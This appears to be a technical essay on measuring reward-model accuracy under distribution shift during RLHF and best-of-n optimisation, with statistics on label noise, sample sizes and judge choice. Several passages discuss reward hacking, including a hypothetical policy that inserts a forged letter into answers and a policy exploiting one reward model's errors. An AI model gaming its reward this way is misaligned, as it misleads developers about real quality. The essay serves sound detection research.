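1. Set aside prompts that neither the reward model nor the policy trains on, and use the same ones throughout.
2. Save the policy at several points in training, including the start. For best-of-n, choose several values of $n$.
3. At each point, sample at least two responses per prompt with the same sampling settings. Store every response with its prompt, its checkpoint and its proxy reward.
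4. Ask people or an independent judge to compare responses in random order, without telling them which checkpoint wrote which. Give some of the pairs to more than one labeller.
5. Plot the results against both the KL divergence from the initial policy and the average proxy reward.

The prompts stay fixed because new prompts would add their own distribution shift. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) separated prompt shift from response shift by translating English text into French, Spanish and German. A small summarisation reward model was 72.3% accurate on the English originals, 70.3% with translated prompts and 65.7% with translated responses. Translation is very different from policy optimisation, which may not cause drops of the same size.

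Labellers' preferences can also change over time. To guard against this, Stiennon and colleagues included the same kind of comparison in most batches, between a summary from the supervised model and the original author's own summary. If labellers' preference between these had drifted, a trend across policies might have come from the labellers.

The reward model and the labellers also have to judge the same text. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) compared the ratings that Anthropic's reward model predicted for successive policies with ratings from crowdworkers. The predictions were much too high. But the reward model had scored single replies added to conversations that other models had written, while the crowdworkers had held whole conversations with the policies. When the reward model scored the crowdworkers'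 conversations instead, a significant part of the discrepancy disappeared.

Averaging $\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over a trained policy's own samples estimates its KL divergence from the reference policy. Gao and colleagues found that this divergence works well for tracking a single method but poorly for comparing methods. Stiennon and colleagues had already seen this with human judges, who rated summaries from best-of-n and PPO as similar in quality at the same average proxy reward, although the PPO policy had moved further in KL divergence.

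Bai and colleagues also found that proxy reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence for much of training. They explain that a small change to the policy shifts the reward in proportion to the size of the change, but shifts the KL divergence in proportion to the square of that size. Checkpoints at KL divergences of 1, 4, 9 and 16 nats would therefore be about evenly spaced in proxy reward.

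### Pairs from one policy and pairs from two policies

A within-policy comparison pairs two responses from the same checkpoint. A between-policy comparison pairs a response from the optimised policy with one from the initial policy. A reward model can do well on one kind and badly on the other.

Suppose training has led the policy to put the forged letter into every answer about *Middlemarch*. Both answers in a within-policy pair then contain the letter, so its effect on the scores cancels, and the reward model may still pick the answer with the right date nine times out of ten. But it scores these answers 8 and the initial policy's answers 4, which implies that people will prefer the new answers 98% of the time. A reader who checked the letter would nearly always prefer the initial policy's answers. The within-policy accuracy of 90% would not reveal that the reward model is wrong on nearly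 every comparison between the two policies.

The opposite can happen if the policy has learned to give almost the same excellent answer every time. Nobody can rank two such answers reliably, so within-policy accuracy is close to 50%, even though the reward model correctly scores the policy's outputs higher than before. Within-policy accuracy indicates whether further selection from this policy would help, while between-policy comparisons indicate whether the optimisation so far has helped.

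Accuracy alone is a poor summary of comparisons between the initial and optimised policies. If people prefer the optimised policy's response in 80% of pairs, a reward model that always prefers it is 80% accurate but wrong on every pair where optimisation made the response worse. It is better to compare the win rate that the reward model's scores predict with the actual win rate, and to report accuracy separately for the pairs that the initial policy won.

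Score differences may also not add up across checkpoints. Suppose response A scores 2 points above B, B scores 2 points above C, and people's choices match both gaps. Bai and colleagues point out that people may still prefer A to C less often than a gap of 4 implies. Comparing neighbouring checkpoints with each other, as well as with the initial policy, would reveal this.

### When accuracy falls because the answers are closer

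In the earlier simple case, where the reward model's errors are independent normal noise, accuracy on random pairs is 75% if the gold reward and the noise both have a standard deviation of 1. If training makes the policy more consistent, so that the standard deviation of its gold reward drops to 0.5, accuracy falls to 65% even though the noise is unchanged. The fall still matters to a developer who wants to keep optimising, because only 20% of any further proxy gain would be real, down from 50%.

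Stiennon and colleagues report how often their reward models and labellers agreed on within-policy pairs, all sampled at the same temperature. The margins are one standard error:

| Policy that wrote both summaries | 6.7B reward model and a labeller | 1.3B reward model and a labeller | Two labellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, supervised | 70.8% ± 1.8 | 65.8% ± 2.0 | 68.6% ± 1.7 |
| 6.7B, supervised | 69.7% ± 1.1 | 67.5% ± 1.1 | 70.8% ± 2.6 |
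| 6.7B, after PPO | 62.3% ± 2.1 | 57.4% ± 2.0 | 60.4% ± 5.9 |

Before and after PPO, the larger reward model agreed with a labeller about as often as another labeller did. Its agreement with labellers fell by about 7 points after PPO, but the labellers' agreement with one another fell by about 10 points, so the reward model's drop may not be damage from distribution shift.

A rough correction is possible. Suppose that labellers pick the better response with the same probability on every pair, and that their mistakes are independent of one another's and of the reward model's. If two labellers agree with probability $L$, and the reward model agrees with a labeller with probability $m$, then the reward model's true accuracy is

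$$\frac12 + \frac{m-\frac12}{\sqrt{2L-1}}.$$

This gives 81% for the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised policy and 77% after PPO, so the correction removes about half of the fall. But the correction is very imprecise: changing the labellers' agreement after PPO by one standard error in either direction gives a corrected accuracy as low as 72% or as high as 91%. Too few pairs had two labels, which is the main reason the data can't show whether the reward model became worse at judging.

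The reward model in this comparison had already trained on some optimised outputs. About 8,700 of its 65,000 training comparisons were pairs from a single PPO policy that had been trained against an earlier reward model. A reward model without such data might have done worse.

Bai and colleagues found a similar decline without changing the policy. They kept only pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, and accuracy fell as they raised it. They give several reasons: good responses are harder to tell apart, the training data contain few of them, and two high-scoring responses tend to be close in quality. Collecting more comparisons of good responses would directly fix only the shortage of data.

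Matching pairs by quality gap is another way to control for closeness. The labellers for *Llama 2* recorded how much better the preferred response was. Meta's helpfulness reward model was 80.7% accurate on "significantly better" pairs, 67.5% on "better", 60.9% on "slightly better" and 54.7% on the closest pairs. If the four grades were equally common, its overall accuracy would be 66%. If they made up 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the pairs, it would be 62%, even though accuracy within each grade was the same. A developer can remove this effect by calculating accuracy within each grade and averaging the results with the same weights at every checkpoint. This method relies on labellers using the grades consistently, which they may not do once all the responses are good.

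### How many labels does this take?

With $N$ independent pairs and accuracy $p$, the standard error of the measured accuracy is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. At 70% accuracy, 400 pairs give a 95% interval of about ±4.5 points. The interval for the difference in accuracy between two checkpoints, each measured on 400 pairs, is about ±6.4 points, so a fall of 5 points could easily be due to chance. Detecting a fall from 70% to 65% with 80% probability takes roughly 1,400 pairs at each checkpoint.

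Several pairs from one prompt provide less information than the same number from different prompts, because a reward model that misjudges one answer to a question tends to misjudge others. If 400 pairs come from 100 prompts, and the correlation between results for the same prompt is 0.2, they provide about as much information as 250 independent pairs, and the interval widens to ±5.7 points. Adding prompts therefore narrows the interval more than adding pairs per prompt.

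It is tempting to save labels by reusing those from the initial policy. Best-of-n makes a response at quantile $F$ of the proxy reward $nF^{n-1}$ times as common, so one can give labelled initial samples these weights and calculate the average gold reward that best-of-n would reach. Unequal weights make the average noisier, as if there were fewer samples. The effective share of the sample is

$$\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}[w]\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]} = \frac{2n-1}{n^2},$$

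which is the reciprocal of the average ratio $C^{\pi}$ for best-of-n. For 2,000 labelled samples this gives:

| $n$ | Effective number of samples |
|---|---|
| 4 | 875 |
| 16 | 242 |
| 100 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 4 |

At $n = 1{,}000$, almost all of the estimate comes from a few top-scoring responses. Using pairs shrinks the effective sample further, because each pair's weight is the product of two weights, so the effective share is squared. If the 2,000 samples form 1,000 separate pairs, the effective sample at $n = 16$ is only about 15 pairs.

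The method is unusable for policies trained with PPO. The average ratio is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, so the effective share is at most one in 1.2 million at 14 nats, the KL distance of Stiennon and colleagues' larger final policy.

Strong selection therefore requires fresh samples, but not many more labels. Each within-policy pair for best-of-1,000 requires two batches of 1,000 responses sampled from the policy. A labeller compares the response that the reward model scores highest in one batch with the one it scores highest in the other. Four hundred such pairs require 800,000 responses but only 400 labels.

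A warning signal that needed no labels would be cheaper. LeVine and colleagues tried an "energy score", a function of the reward model's outputs that should be lower when a pair resembles the training data:

$$S = -\log\big(e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}\big).$$

The detector identified translated responses moderately well, with an AUC of 0.73. But its score falls whenever rewards rise, and optimisation raises rewards. It would therefore score two answers with the forged letter as more familiar than two ordinary answers.

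### Separate reward models and fresh comparisons

Bai and colleagues also tested robustness without new human labels. They split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one model (the training model) and used the other (the test model) only to score the policy's responses. To make the scores comparable, they subtracted each model's average score on a common set of samples. The two scores stayed close for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the training model's score rose above the test model's, a sign that the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to the training model. Larger reward models were more robust than small ones.

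Bai and colleagues don't consider the results conclusive, because the two reward models may make the same mistakes, as members of an ensemble can. The test can therefore understate the problem.

As a remedy, they collected new comparisons from crowdworkers on their latest policies roughly every week for about five weeks. Each time, they added these to the old comparisons and retrained both the reward model and the policy. They deployed several snapshots at once because reinforcement learning makes a policy's outputs less varied. The process produced 22,000 comparisons.

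To check that the gain didn't come only from having more data, Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on datasets of equal size. One had about 44,000 comparisons of the original model's responses. The other had about 15,000 of those, 15,000 involving responses picked by an earlier reward model (usually from 16 candidates), and 15,000 involving policies trained with reinforcement learning. They then trained a policy against each reward model with identical settings, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained against the mixed-data reward model. The newer comparisons may also have had better labels, since Bai and colleagues think the quality of their crowdworkers probably improved during the project.

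The experiment measures the policies, so it doesn't show how much fresh data improved the reward model's accuracy. Bai and colleagues report that their final reward model was 74% accurate on held-out comparisons from the original model, 70% on those from best-of-n selection and 67% on those from the trained policies. Accuracy fell across the three sources even though the reward model had trained on data from all of them. Without an earlier reward model's results on the same test sets, these figures can't show how much the fresh data helped.

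Meta did the same on a larger scale for *Llama 2*, with over 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches and five successive versions of the chat model. Meta warned that a reward model's accuracy can quickly degrade on a new policy's responses, so it collected comparisons from the latest models before each round of training. It kept the older public datasets in the mixture because they did no visible harm and might make reward hacking harder.

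Meta also held out 1,000 comparisons from every batch, but its main accuracy figures pool these and cover only the final reward models. Testing the previous reward model on each new batch's held-out comparisons, and then the retrained model on the same comparisons, would measure how much accuracy had fallen and how much retraining restored, without extra labels. This would not be a within-policy test, because the two responses in Meta's pairs came from different versions of the model.

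More recent studies also use the current policy's samples but measure something else. Bukharin and colleagues (2025) updated their reward model with adversarial examples, but they didn't measure its accuracy on pairs from an ordinary optimised policy before and after the update. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) keeps its judges fixed and has no reliable measure of their agreement with the gold judge on fresh pairs. The policy ratings can't provide one, because the proxy judge's ratings and the gold judge's come from separate fits. Even identical ratings wouldn't mean that the two judges preferred the same stories.

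*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) comes closer, because it compared the judge's average reward with the policy's true accuracy throughout training. However, these averages can match even when the judge can't rank right answers above wrong ones. For example, the average reward from a judge that gave every answer 0.6 would exactly match the accuracy of a policy that was right 60% of the time.

### Choosing the independent standard

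Human judgement is the obvious standard when the aim is to please people, but people who vote quickly miss some errors. Bai and colleagues didn't expect their crowdworkers to check facts, and the crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Labellers working this way would probably approve the forged letter.

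A few hundred pairs that labellers research and discuss may be more useful for finding serious flaws than thousands labelled quickly. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The researchers agreed with one another on only about 65% of the hardest pairs, which came from a single optimised policy, but on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed.

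A larger reward model can easily score every response, but it tends to make the same mistakes as the model under test. Stiennon and colleagues' two reward models agreed with each other on 78.8% of pairs from the larger supervised policy. The correction for label noise implies that they would have agreed on only about 67% if their errors had been independent. Some of the extra agreement could come from pairs that are easy for every judge. But both models learned from the same labels, so they probably share errors too, and agreement between such models is weak evidence that either is right.

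A judge from another model family, trained on other data, should share fewer mistakes with the reward model it checks, but it may also be less accurate. On Meta's helpfulness comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with the labellers 58.6% of the time in 2023, while Meta's own reward model agreed 63.2% of the time. Current judges are much stronger, but when a judge and a reward model disagree, it is still unclear which one is wrong.

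One can combine an automated judge with a small number of human labels. For example, the judge labels 10,000 pairs, people label 400 of them, and the average difference between their labels on those 400 corrects the estimate from all 10,000. This removes the judge's average bias, but the gain in precision depends on how often the judge matches the human labels. If it matches on 90% of pairs, the interval for a reward model with 70% accuracy shrinks from ±4.5 points with the 400 human labels alone to about ±3.2. If it matches on 80%, the simple correction is no more precise than the human labels alone. Two of Stiennon and colleagues' labellers agreed on only about 60% to 71% of within-policy pairs, so no judge is likely to match single human labels often enough to improve precision this way.

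Checkable answers have almost no label noise, and software can grade as many as the policy can write. They are the best choice for maths and code, provided the checker recognises equivalent answers and the final answer is what matters. A developer of a general chat model could include some checkable prompts to measure the reward model's accuracy precisely on the optimised policy's own answers. This wouldn't reveal a growing preference for long answers or invented sources on the other prompts, so people would still have to read the answers to those.
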